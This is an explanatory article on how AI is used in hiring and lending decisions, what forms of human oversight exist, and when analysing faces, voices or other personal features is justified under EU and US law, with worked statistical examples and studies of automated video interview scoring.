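# Human oversight of AI in personnel and loan decisions, and when analysing images, video or other personal features is justified

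## How does AI take part in personnel and loan decisions?

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, rate staff and help decide whom to promote or dismiss. Lenders use it to estimate whether an applicant will repay. In both fields the software usually works alongside people, and laws and company policies often require someone to check its output. Such arrangements are called human oversight, which includes any way people check, correct or stop an AI system before or while an organisation uses it.

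Employers, lenders, regulators and researchers disagree about what personal information software may justifiably analyse, from income records to a face on video. They also disagree about whether human review makes the resulting decisions fairer or more accurate. Both disputes depend on what the software does at each stage and where a person intervenes.

### A job application

By the time a woman uploads her CV for a store manager job at a retailer, software has probably already played a part in the hiring process. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, divide this process into sourcing, screening, selection and evaluation. Their sourcing stage includes the tools that draft the advertisement, choose who sees it and suggest vacancies to job seekers. If someone doesn't apply because they never saw the advertisement, reviewers have no application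 to consider.

A program called a parser turns a CV into features, which are pieces of information about a person that a model uses, such as years in retail, a degree or a phrase like "led a team of twelve". Feature analysis means automatically extracting and scoring features from documents, images, video, voice or records. A model combines the features into a score, such as an estimate of how well the candidate fits the job description. The employer may then apply a threshold (for example, no interview below 60 points), rank the candidates, or do both. Some screening tools also collect new material to score. Fabris and colleagues describe questionnaires, games that measure psychological traits, and automated video interviews, in which software scores the words, voice or images in a recorded interview.

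A recruiter typically steps in once there is a shortlist. Interviewers then meet the candidates and a manager decides whom to hire, although software may still run background checks or estimate what salary a candidate would accept.

The process is much the same after hiring. A model may use sales figures, attendance records and managers' comments to rate performance, suggest people for promotion or predict who will resign. Fabris and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 98% of 300 HR leaders at US companies expected software and algorithms to assist with layoff decisions that year. "Assist" could mean anything from providing a spreadsheet to producing a ranked list, so the figure shows how widely the tools are used but little about how much managers delegate to them. The same researchers point out that employers can reuse data on staff turnover, often collected to improve hiring, to decide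 whom to dismiss. Unlike a recruiter reading a CV, a manager reviewing a dismissal score knows the employee and can use that knowledge to correct the score, but may also be influenced by personal dislike.

### A loan application

Suppose a man applies online to borrow €8,000. The lender's software checks his identity and looks for signs of fraud. It then gathers his declared income, his payslips or bank transactions, and his record at a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories. If he earns €2,400 a month and pays €600 of it on other debts, his debt-to-income ratio is 25%. The scoring model combines this ratio with other features to estimate his probability of default, the chance that he will fail to repay within a set period.

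The lender must set thresholds to turn that probability into a decision. Suppose it earns €6 on every €100 lent to a borrower who repays, and loses €60 on every €100 lent to one who defaults. With *p* as the probability of default, the loan breaks even when 6(1 − *p*) = 60*p*, so *p* is about 9%. The lender might approve automatically below 5%, refuse automatically above 12%, and send the cases in between to an underwriter, an employee who assesses lending risk. The underwriter can ask for a new employment contract or the reason for a missed payment. People influence every outcome by choosing the thresholds, but they look at individual applicants only in the middle band.

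Between May and August 2025, supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB) asked 13 banks how they use AI. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the ten banks that used AI for credit scoring generally described it as support for human decisions. The exception was small retail loans, for which the ECB wrote on one slide that banks "sometimes" automate decisions and on another that they "often" do. Some banks give closer human attention to larger loans, more complex products and decisions with a greater impact. Banks also use AI to monitor loans after granting them.

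### Deciding, recommending and preparing information

An AI system makes the decision if its output takes effect without further human action, as when it approves a small loan or emails a rejection to a candidate who lacks a required licence. It makes a recommendation if it proposes an outcome, such as "refuse" or "interview", and a person accepts the proposal or overrides it by deciding differently. It only prepares information if it extracts or summarises facts without proposing an outcome, for example by listing each candidate's previous jobs or working out an applicant's monthly income from payslips. Recommendations and prepared information are both forms of decision support, in which a person uses the AI output as one input to a decision that they make and are responsible for.

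These labels describe how an organisation designed the process, which may differ from how it works in practice. An average job posting draws more than 100 candidates, according to Fabris and colleagues. If software ranks 100 applicants, ten to a page, and the recruiter reads only two pages, 80 people drop out without anyone deciding to reject them. The recruiter could truthfully call the ranking an aid, but the ranking and the recruiter's available time determined who was excluded. Software that prepares information for the recruiter can have a similar effect. If the parser misses six years of relevant work because the candidate used an unusual job title, the recruiter reviews a record that looks complete but omits those years.

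The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, calls this problem "quasi-automation" in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One of its examples is the Polish public employment service, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were authorised to override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it operated autonomously.

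### Forms of human oversight

Engineers and regulators commonly distinguish three positions that a person can occupy while a system runs.

| Form | What the person does | Job application | Loan application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Takes part in each decision before it takes effect | A recruiter reads every CV before any rejection goes out | An underwriter signs off every approval and refusal |
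| Human-on-the-loop | Watches the system and can intervene, without handling each case | An HR manager follows daily rejection rates and can pause the screening | A credit officer follows approvals and pulls out unusual cases |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Takes no part while the system runs | Software rejects everyone below a set score | Software grants or refuses small loans by itself |

Organisations do not use the terms consistently. The ECB found that some banks used "human in the loop" to mean only that an employee would explain the credit decision to a customer who asked. Such an explanation may be valuable, but it comes after the decision and does not change it, so the employee is not in the loop in the table's sense. The difference matters because several legal duties depend on how much a person takes part in the decision.

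People can also oversee a model before it is used. A lender can run a new model on old applications, compare its predictions with what borrowers later did, and check approval rates for different groups. An employer can have staff look for features with no plausible link to the job. The EDPS regards oversight during use as potentially the most consequential, because a reviewer can still intervene before an output affects someone. But testing beforehand can reveal patterns that no reviewer would notice one file at a time. At the banks in the ECB's sample, the model does not learn from new cases after deployment, so underwriters work with the same model that staff tested, although the applicants may change.

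People who review an AI system's recommendations during use can rely on them too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, as when an underwriter sees "refuse", assumes that the model has found something and moves on. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's recommendation even when following it would give better results, as when a recruiter ignores the software after once seeing it make an absurd match. The override rate is weak evidence of which problem is present. A rate of 3% could come from careful people checking a good model or from tired people clicking "accept". The EDPS raises a similar doubt about a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, where an external audit found that police officers followed the recommendation in 95% of cases.

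### Unequal treatment and how to measure it

The law restricts unequal treatment based on protected characteristics, such as sex, race, age or disability. Deleting such a characteristic from the data does not remove its influence, because other features may act as proxies that carry information about it. Fabris and colleagues note that voice timbre in a video interview may indicate gender, and that names or spoken languages on a CV may indicate a migration background. In lending, a postcode can reveal a lot about ethnicity where neighbourhoods are segregated.

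A common first check for unequal results is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software puts forward 60 men and 30 women. The rates are 30% and 20%, so the ratio is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign that needs explaining, but it does not by itself prove discrimination.

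The ratio can also make a disparity look smaller than it is. If women pass each of three hiring stages at 0.9 times the rate of men, every stage meets the 0.8 threshold, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. In lending, where approval rates may be high, the result depends on whether approvals or refusals are compared. With approval rates of 72% and 63%, the ratio is 0.88, which looks acceptable. But the refusal rates are 28% and 37%, so the lender refuses applicants from the second group about a third more often.

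### The missing outcomes

Selection rates show who was accepted, but it is harder to establish whether they were the right people, because an organisation sees outcomes only for those it accepted. If a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applications and 35 of those loans end in default, it knows that 5% of its approved borrowers failed to repay. It cannot count its wrongful refusals, because it does not know how many of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid. Employers face a larger gap, since an employer that hires one of 100 applicants learns something about that person's work and nothing about the work of the other 99.

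Developers train a model on past cases from which people or earlier software had already removed some kinds of applicant, and they usually measure its accuracy on the same filtered group. Fabris and colleagues describe a feedback loop across the stages of hiring. Screening models are often trained to predict tenure, which a dismissal shortens, so earlier dismissals affect how a model assesses the next round of candidates. Employment outcomes are also less objective than loan outcomes, because a performance rating is a supervisor's opinion, whereas a missed repayment is a fact. The researchers list gender and race stereotypes among the influences on such ratings.

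Reviewers also get lopsided feedback. If an underwriter overrides a refusal and approves the loan, both the underwriter and their boss will eventually find out whether the borrower repays. If the underwriter overrides an approval and refuses the loan, neither will learn whether the applicant would have repaid. Since only mistaken approvals come to light, reviewers have a reason to lean towards refusal.

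The same gap makes it hard to compare reviewers with models. Suppose underwriters approve half of the borderline cases and only 3% of those borrowers default. The underwriters may have chosen well, using documents that the model lacked, or the whole borderline group may have been safer than the model estimated. Records of approved loans can't show which explanation is right. A lender could learn more by approving a small random share of borderline applicants and accepting some extra defaults. It could also check credit bureau records to see whether people it refused went on to repay another lender, but employers have no equivalent records for the applicants they reject.

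### How common these systems are

SHRM, a US association for HR professionals that also sells AI training, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. It found that 39% worked in organisations that used AI in HR, and 27% reported its use in recruiting, the most common area. Extra-large organisations were more likely to use AI in HR (60%) than small ones (33%). Large employers receive more applications, so the share of applicants who encounter AI in recruiting is probably higher than 27%. SHRM lists screening and matching CVs, writing job postings and scheduling interviews among the most common recruiting uses. Of the respondents, 56% said they did not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

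The headline figures for finance are much higher, but they cover every use of AI, from fraud alerts to meeting minutes. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reported that 92% of EU banks were deploying AI, and named credit scoring as one of several uses. In Britain, joint surveys of financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority showed adoption rising from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). Adoption reached 86% in the survey reported in October 2026 by Jakubowski (2026) in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*.

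The ECB's material allows a rough estimate for credit scoring alone. Its ten credit-scoring banks made up about 67% of the "significant institutions" (large banks the ECB supervises directly) that reported using AI for credit scoring in production, which implies roughly 15 banks. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, drew on 2024 data from 110 significant institutions, which would make the share about one in seven. They also reported a strong increase in AI use since 2023, including for credit scoring. The share depends heavily on what counts as AI. Singh and colleagues noted that it was still unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers logistic regression, a statistical method behind many conventional credit scores. A bank outside the one in seven may therefore still approve loans automatically with an older kind of model.

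British firms appear cautious about handing over control. According to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) that relays a Financial Times report on the 2026 survey, 80% of firms use AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), but only 2% give them a high degree of autonomy. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire. Only 24% said they deeply understood the AI systems they bought from outside suppliers, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. Even if such a firm has a person review the AI's output, it may have little to tell that person about when the system fails.

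### What language models have changed

Older CV screening tools mostly matched keywords and fixed fields. A general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can compare a whole CV with a job description in ordinary prose, match different job titles that mean the same thing, and write a summary with reasons for its score. Fabris and colleagues also describe language models that write job descriptions, and they expect chatbots to move beyond basic screening questions to finding and evaluating candidates. Applicants use the same models to tailor their CVs, which makes applications quicker to send and harder to tell apart.

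A recruiter can now set up a screening tool by typing a paragraph of instructions for a language model, without any records of past hires. This avoids directly copying the employer's old decisions, but nobody has fitted the score to how people later performed in the job. The model applies associations it learned from its general training text, and a small change in the instructions may reorder the candidates. Its fluent explanations can also make a poorly supported score look sound to a reviewer.

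Lenders have moved more slowly. None of the banks in the ECB's workshops used generative AI, which includes language models, for credit scoring, citing development time, cost and trustworthiness. Most used models built from decision trees, which split applicants step by step on features such as income or past arrears. Banks have adopted language models mainly for tasks other than the credit decision itself. The EBA found that 55% of surveyed banks used general-purpose AI or AI agents in consumer-facing processes, most commonly to flag suspicious activity, help call-centre staff and answer customers' questions.

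## When is it necessary to analyse a feature of a person?

Whether an employer or lender is justified in analysing a recording of a person depends less on the kind of data than on what it wants to learn from it. Suppose a candidate for a call-centre job records a video in which she responds to a mock customer complaint. The employer could compare her face with her identity card to confirm that she took the test herself. It could assess whether she understood the complaint and offered a sensible remedy. Or it could use software to estimate from her expression and tone of voice how conscientious she is.

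### Facts, work samples and personal traits

When an organisation checks a fact, such as an applicant's identity or the authenticity of a payslip, someone can establish the right answer in another way. If software wrongly reports that a loan applicant's selfie doesn't match his passport, an employee can compare the two. The lender can also measure the software's error rate by testing it on pairs of photos that it knows do or don't match. The doubts are about whether the lender needs to scan a face at all and whom the errors affect. Facial recognition software tends to be less accurate for Black people than for White people, as Booth, Hickman and colleagues noted in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2021).

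Other images show what the decision is about. A photograph of a weld shows a welder's work, and photographs of a house show part of what a mortgage lender could sell if the borrower stopped paying. These images are clearly relevant, so the remaining questions are whether the sample is typical and whether the software judges it well. Sometimes a person's voice or manner is itself the work. A broadcaster, for example, has good reason to assess a newsreader's diction, but not to draw conclusions from it about the newsreader's honesty.

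Inferring a trait from a face, voice or manner is harder to defend because the recording must reveal the trait and the trait must affect job performance or loan repayment. Suppose a video score has a correlation of 0.30 with conscientiousness, and conscientiousness has a correlation of 0.25 with job performance. If the score has no other connection with performance, its correlation with performance will be only 0.30 × 0.25, or 0.075, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Wrong scores are also difficult to detect, because nobody can check a candidate's true conscientiousness the way a clerk can check a passport. A lender estimating honesty from an applicant's voice would have the same problems.

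### A test in five steps

No single law contains the whole of the following test, but each step has a counterpart in data protection law, discrimination law or the practice of psychological testing. An organisation can justify analysing a feature if:

1. the feature bears on the decision;
2. it adds to what the organisation already knows;
3. no less intrusive means would do;
4. the gain outweighs the errors and any unequal effects on different groups;
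5. the person can learn of the analysis and contest the result.

The table applies the steps to one example of each use.

| Step | Selfie matched to an identity card for an online loan | Translation test for a translator's job | Personality score from a recorded interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears on the decision | Yes, the lender must know who is borrowing | Yes, the test is a small piece of the job | Only if the recording reveals the trait and the trait affects the work |
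| Adds to what is known | Yes, if a thief could otherwise apply with a stolen card | Yes, a degree shows past training but not present skill | Often little, once the employer has assessed the answers |
| No less intrusive means | Uncertain, since a branch visit or bank login may be enough | Yes, a short test reveals little else about the person | Doubtful, since a work sample may predict as well |
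| Gain outweighs harm | Yes, if false mismatches are rare in every group and staff resolve them quickly | Yes, if the marking accepts different good translations | Hard to show, since errors may follow accent, disability or culture |
| Person can contest it | Yes, by showing the card to an employee | Yes, by pointing to a sentence marked wrong | Barely, since there is no agreed fact to point to |

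The selfie check passes most easily if the lender offers an alternative to people who can't or won't use it. A pass also covers only the purpose that the lender tested. If the lender kept the selfie and later used it to estimate the applicant's age or health, it would have to start again from the first step. The entries for the personality score are predictions about a typical product, and good evidence could change them. The second step in particular requires numerical evidence.

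### How much a feature adds

A feature can predict performance and still be almost no help to an employer that already has better information. Validity is how well a score measures or predicts what it is meant to. Incremental validity is how much a feature improves prediction beyond the information already in use.

Take an invented employer that scores the text of candidates' interview answers. The text score correlates 0.40 with later job performance. A supplier offers a second score, computed from the video, which correlates 0.15 with performance and 0.30 with the text score. If the employer gives the two scores the best possible weights, the combined correlation *R* follows from the formula for two predictors:

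R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 r₁ r₂ r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ is the text score's correlation with performance, r₂ is the video score's, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two scores. The result is (0.16 + 0.0225 − 0.036) / 0.91, or about 0.161. Its square root, the combined correlation of both scores with performance, is about 0.401, compared with 0.400 for the text score alone.

The gain is tiny because the two scores overlap. People with good text scores tend to have good video scores, so the video score would have a correlation of 0.40 × 0.30, or 0.12, with performance even if it added no new information. Only the remaining 0.03 reflects information that the text score lacks.

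Suppose the employer hires the top tenth of candidates. If scores and performance follow the usual bell curve, the average score in that tenth is about 1.755 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation measures how widely people differ). Multiplying this by the correlation between scores and performance gives the average performance of those hired, which the video analysis raises from about 0.702 standard deviations above the mean to about 0.704. If one standard deviation of performance were worth €10,000 a year, the video analysis would bring in about €22 a year per hire, before subtracting its cost. To detect such a small improvement reliably, the employer would need performance records for more than 6,000 employees.

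A poorly weighted feature can also make selection worse. If the employer averaged the two scores, the combined correlation would fall to about 0.341 and the average performance of those hired to about 0.599. A recruiter who gives both scores similar weight would make much the same mistake. But if the two scores had been unrelated, the best weighting would have produced a correlation of 0.427 and average performance of about 0.750. A weak predictor is therefore worth considering when it measures something the other score does not.

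The same overlap occurs in lending. Suppose that 6% of people who apply for a loan at night later default, compared with 4% of those who apply by day. Suppose also that 60% of the night applicants have heavy debts, compared with 20% of the day applicants, and that 8% of heavily indebted borrowers default, compared with 3% of the rest, whatever time they apply. The difference in debts then fully explains the difference in default rates, so a lender that knows an applicant's debts learns nothing more about the risk of default from the time of day. A lender that doesn't know the debts could ask about them, and would then have a relevant fact that the applicant can check and correct.

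### What a score picks up and what it misses

The correlations above are calculated as if the scores and performance figures were accurate, but both may be faulty. Specialists in psychological measurement distinguish construct contamination, where a score picks up things irrelevant to what it is meant to measure, from construct deficiency, where it misses relevant things. If software values a house from photographs, sunshine and tasteful furniture may affect the valuation (contamination), while damp behind a wall is missed (deficiency).

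Either fault counts as bias in the technical sense only if it affects groups differently. Booth and colleagues give the example of a system that judges candidates from tone of voice and nonverbal behaviour after training only on White people. It may miss how other candidates show competence (deficiency), and may also judge them by patterns that are meaningful only among White candidates (contamination). Booth and colleagues add that a difference in average scores does not by itself prove bias, since an accurate measure of height will show that men are taller than women on average.

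Collecting more data to fill a gap in the evidence often brings in information that should not affect the decision. For example, one payslip is poor evidence of a freelancer's income. Twelve months of bank transactions would fill the gap, but they would also show the lender pharmacy purchases and donations to a church. The lender could reduce the problem by extracting only the monthly income.

Performance ratings can be contaminated too, and not only by stereotypes. If supervisors like steady eye contact and the video software scores it highly, the score will predict the ratings even if eye contact makes no difference to the work. Some of the invented video score's 0.15 could come from this shared preference. Even repayment depends partly on the lender's terms, because a higher interest rate makes a loan harder to repay.

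### Necessity in European law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must limit personal data to what is necessary for its purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. Most of the legal grounds for using personal data, including performing a contract and pursuing a legitimate interest, also require the use to be necessary. The organisation must be able to show that it complies, even if no one has proved harm.

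Personal data can be useful to a company without being necessary. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), the French company SNCF Connect required customers buying train tickets online to state whether they were "Monsieur" or "Madame", and used the titles to personalise its commercial messages. The court found that this did not appear indispensable to selling a ticket. Processing is not necessary if less restrictive means could reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment*. The court also held that a customer's possible right to object does not affect whether the processing is necessary. An employer therefore could not justify an unnecessary video analysis by pointing out that candidates may object to it. With correlations of 0.400 and 0.401, the employer would struggle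 to argue that the text score alone was less effective in any practical sense.

The GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include health, ethnic origin, religious belief and trade union membership. They also include biometric data when an organisation uses them to identify a person uniquely. A selfie check is therefore covered, while software that infers personality from a video may fall outside the biometric category because it doesn't try to establish who the person is. That software may still be covered if it reveals health or ethnic origin, and the EU's AI Act separately bans most emotion recognition at work.

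Consent is a weak basis when a person who refuses could lose a job or not be hired, which is another reason to offer an alternative to a face scan. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would add an exception for identity verification. According to an article on Mondaq, the exception would apply where the biometric data are necessary for the check and under the person's sole control. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, in an opinion, EU regulators encouraged the Commission to make clear that organisations should use less intrusive methods where this is reasonable.

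Consumer lenders have more specific rules. The EDPS (2021) urged lawmakers to specify which data lenders may use and to prohibit the use of special categories of data. The resulting Consumer Credit Directive, in the text published by the Council of the EU, limits credit assessments to relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. That information must be "necessary and proportionate to the nature, duration, value and risks of the credit". Lenders may not use special categories of data or information from social networks. A year of transactions might therefore be proportionate for an €8,000 loan but not for a €150 purchase in instalments.

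The directive also gives applicants a right to an explanation and a review when a lender automates the assessment, which corresponds to the fifth step of the test. The directive has applied since 20 November 2026 and does not cover loans to buy property or loans above €100,000, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023). Its ban on using special categories of data applies to assessing creditworthiness, so the ban alone does not rule out a selfie check for identity.

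### Business necessity in US law

US discrimination law requires employers to justify a practice when it has a disparate impact, meaning that it appears neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. It does not require them to justify every feature they use. A disparate impact claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, proceeds in three stages.

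Suppose the invented video score reduces the proportion of women among those hired. A rejected candidate must first prove that this score causes the disparity. The employer must then demonstrate that the score is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the candidate can still win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. An obvious alternative would be to use the text score alone, but the candidate would need figures like those in the worked example, which the employer holds.

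Title VII does not define business necessity. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school education or a pass in an intelligence test, because neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out a much weaker standard in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026). Under this standard, an employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and similar procedures are presumed to be job-related. The opinion's main argument is that a stricter standard would push employers to adopt racial quotas to avoid being sued.

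Former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, dispute this reading. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they object to the presumption and to the opinion's heavy reliance on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The presumption also fits awkwardly with the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel itself recounts that the Supreme Court had left the burden of persuasion on business justification with the plaintiff, and that Congress overrode that ruling in 1991. A presumption in the employer's favour restores much of the advantage employers had under that ruling. The opinion guides federal agencies, but courts can reject it.

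The difference matters for the video score, whose correlation of 0.15 would probably satisfy a standard of "helpful" even though the score adds almost no information beyond the text. Federal guidelines from 1978 directed employers to validate any selection procedure with an adverse impact. In December 2026 the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) pointed out that employers can still face disparate-impact claims without the guidelines.

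Federal credit rules have changed more. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to have a standard close to the third step of the test: a practice with a disparate impact could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably achieve as well. The federal consumer finance regulator removed that standard effective 21 July 2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), an analysis by the NCLC, a consumer advocacy group. Neutral features now breach the rule only if a lender intentionally designs or applies them as proxies to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

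Under the new rule, a lender could use the hour at which someone applied without showing that it needed to, even if this led it to refuse more people from one ethnic group. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws allow such claims for other loans. A lawsuit seeks to overturn the new rule, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the regulator's interpretation.

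### Should prediction be enough?

Someone who cares mainly about results could object that a necessity test is too strict, and that organisations should be free to use any predictive feature as long as the outcomes are fair. Ignoring useful information leads to mistakes that hurt people. A recent immigrant with no credit history may get a loan only if the lender looks at something unusual, such as rent payments. Recruiters already see candidates' faces in interviews, so keeping software away from the video doesn't keep appearance out of the decision. It is also easier for regulators to measure selection rates than to settle whether a feature is necessary.

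This position depends on an agreed meaning of "fair", which doesn't exist. Booth and colleagues describe three ideas of fair distribution: equal results, results in proportion to merit, and results according to need. A shortlist can satisfy one and violate another. Group results can also hide serious errors. If 1,000 people apply and software marks down all five who have facial paralysis, the selection rates for men and women may barely change, and five people are too few for a reliable comparison. An organisation also can't check how the people it rejected would have done.

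Even fair outcomes would not justify the intrusion. If an employer hires one applicant in ten, the other nine undergo the video analysis without benefiting from it, and in the worked example the employer barely benefits either. An applicant can correct a wrong income figure but has no comparable way to challenge a claim that people with similar expressions make poor employees.

Rent payments still pass the test because they bear directly on repayment, they give the lender new information about a person with no credit history, and the applicant can check them. The main disagreement is about features supported only by a correlation, such as the hour of an application or the movement of a face. Someone who gives accuracy more weight than privacy could reasonably accept such a feature if it brought a large and stable improvement. But the organisation should first have to measure how much the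 feature improves on the information it already holds.

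## Does analysing faces, voices or video improve personnel decisions?

Researchers can use recorded job interviews to measure how much each feature adds, because they can score a candidate's words, voice and face separately from the same recording. So far, scoring the face and voice has added little to scoring the words. Most of the research is also limited because it tests whether software agrees with people who watched the same recordings, and rarely tests whether the candidates went on to do the job well.

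### How software scores a recorded interview

In an automated video interview, the candidate answers set questions alone on camera. Software can also conduct a live interview that human recruiters then judge, but that is a different use. In 2021, Booth and colleagues built a research system that followed the usual steps.

Speech recognition software transcribed the answers, and the system counted the words and short phrases in the transcripts. It also measured the voice, including its loudness and small irregularities in its pitch. From the images it measured facial muscle movements, such as a raised eyebrow, and whole-body motion. It summarised each measurement with figures such as the median and the range, and averaged these over the candidate's six answers. This produced about 7,900 numbers per candidate, of which some 7,500 came from the words, 125 from the voice and 250 from the images.

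At least three trained raters watched each candidate's answers and scored the person's hireability and personality. The researchers trained a model to find combinations of features that went with high ratings, then tested it on candidates who were not in the training data. Newer systems often use a language model to process the whole transcript instead of counting words, but most research models are still trained on ratings.

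A model that does well when tested against human ratings has learned to imitate the raters, including any preference unrelated to the work, such as a liking for quick, fluent answers. Developers rely on ratings because they can collect them within days, while performance records take months to build up.

Imitating human ratings can still be useful because software applies the same standard to every candidate, while a recruiter who watches 80 videos in a day gets tired. Kevin Parker, then chief executive of the interview software company HireVue, defended automated scoring this way in SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. Some of his customers interviewed thousands of people a day, and he argued that human reviewers could not evaluate them all consistently. But consistent scores only help an employer if the ratings they are based on relate to job performance.

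### What the face and voice add to the words

The most detailed recent comparison is *AVI-Personality* by Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026). They recruited 646 adults in the United States, all native English speakers, to apply for a fictitious management traineeship. Each person answered six questions on video, producing 3,876 recordings. Two questions were general, such as one about strengths and weaknesses. The other four were each meant to bring out a particular trait, for example by asking how the person usually reacts when someone annoys them.

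Twelve raters, each with nine hours of training, scored personality from 1 to 5, with at least three raters per participant. The researchers used 516 participants to develop the models and kept 130 for the final test. The error is the average squared difference between a model's prediction and the raters' average score, so lower is better. The table gives the best result for each kind of input over four traits: honesty-humility, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The last column gives the square root of the error, in points on the rating scale.

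| What the model analysed | Lowest average squared error | Approximate error in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| Text combined with voice or images | 0.123 | 0.35 |
| Images alone | 0.161 | 0.40 |
| Audio alone | 0.190 | 0.44 |

Adding the face and voice reduced the error by 0.002, a difference that chance could easily produce in a test on 130 people. The images did contain some information of their own. Two image models with different designs had the same errors on every trait, averaging 0.214, which is what would happen if both had given everyone the average score. If 0.214 is roughly the error from guessing, the best image model reduced it by about a quarter and the best text model by about two fifths. The audio figure may overstate how much tone of voice helps, since some speech models also pick up the words.

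Extraversion was a partial exception. The best combined method had an error of 0.111 on that trait, compared with 0.149 for the best text model, so a lively face and voice may contain information that the words don't. An employer hiring tour guides might therefore find some use for the video, provided that extraverted guides do better work. For honesty-humility and agreeableness, text alone gave the lowest errors.

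Two general-purpose language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored the transcripts without any training on these ratings. Their errors were 0.638 and 0.769, much worse than giving everyone the average rating. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The measure also penalises a model for using the scale differently from the raters, so one that ranked everyone correctly but marked each person a point too low would have an error of 1. Even so, the result is a reason for caution when a recruiter sets up a screening tool by typing a few instructions and then applies a fixed cut-off.

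Five professional recruiters also watched the interviews and rated how well each person would meet the requirements of the traineeship. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.379 for the scores and 0.575 for the ranking of candidates, so they agreed better on the ranking but not very well on either. Their separate ratings of integrity, collegiality, social versatility and willingness to develop were so closely correlated that they behaved like a single score. A model that learned from these ratings could report four separate competency scores for each candidate even though the recruiters had formed only one general impression.

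The personality ratings were more consistent, but they correlated only modestly with participants' descriptions of themselves, from 0.22 for honesty-humility to 0.42 for extraversion. Neither is a fully accurate measure of personality, since raters see only a few minutes of behaviour and applicants have reasons to flatter themselves.

Nobody in the study did the traineeship, so the benchmark can't show whether a video score would improve hiring. It also provides little evidence about people whose speech the software might misinterpret, because all participants were native speakers and 51 people with corrupted audio were excluded. The researchers checked whether the human ratings varied with gender, age, education and ethnicity, but did not report whether the models made larger errors for some groups than for others.

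### How a model widened the gap between men and women

The system that Booth and colleagues built shows how such group differences can arise. Their 511 participants were college students in a mock interview where, as in the newer study, no job was at stake. The researchers compared two shortlists of the top 10% of participants, one based on human ratings of hireability and the other on the model's predictions. Men and women had equal selection rates under the human ratings, which gives an adverse impact ratio of 1.0. The model favoured women, and the ratio fell to 0.70.

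The researchers had not given the model anyone's gender, but the voice measurements could act as a proxy for it, so the model could learn any connection between gender and the ratings. The raters had scored women slightly higher, by 0.11 standard deviations, and this gap grew to 0.37 in the model's predictions.

The gap probably grows partly because a model with limited information about individuals keeps most predictions near the middle, which makes a difference between groups larger relative to the spread of the predictions. The predicted hireability scores correlated at 0.43 with the ratings. If a well-calibrated model's predictions are 0.43 times as spread out as the ratings, and the model can recognise gender from the voice, a gap of 0.11 standard deviations becomes 0.11 / 0.43, or about 0.26. Booth and colleagues also suspected that the narrow range of predictions contributed to the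 result.

The ratio of 0.70 depends on only a few people. The reported percentages imply a shortlist of about 51, with roughly 32 women and 19 men according to the raters and 36 women and 15 men according to the model. That difference of four places was enough to change the result from perfect equality to one that would need explaining. The model also widened the average gaps between men and women, which is firmer evidence because it uses everyone's scores and occurred for all seven characteristics that the model predicted. The widening sometimes favoured men. Raters thought men more emotionally stable by 0.36 standard deviations, and the model increased that gap to 0.66.

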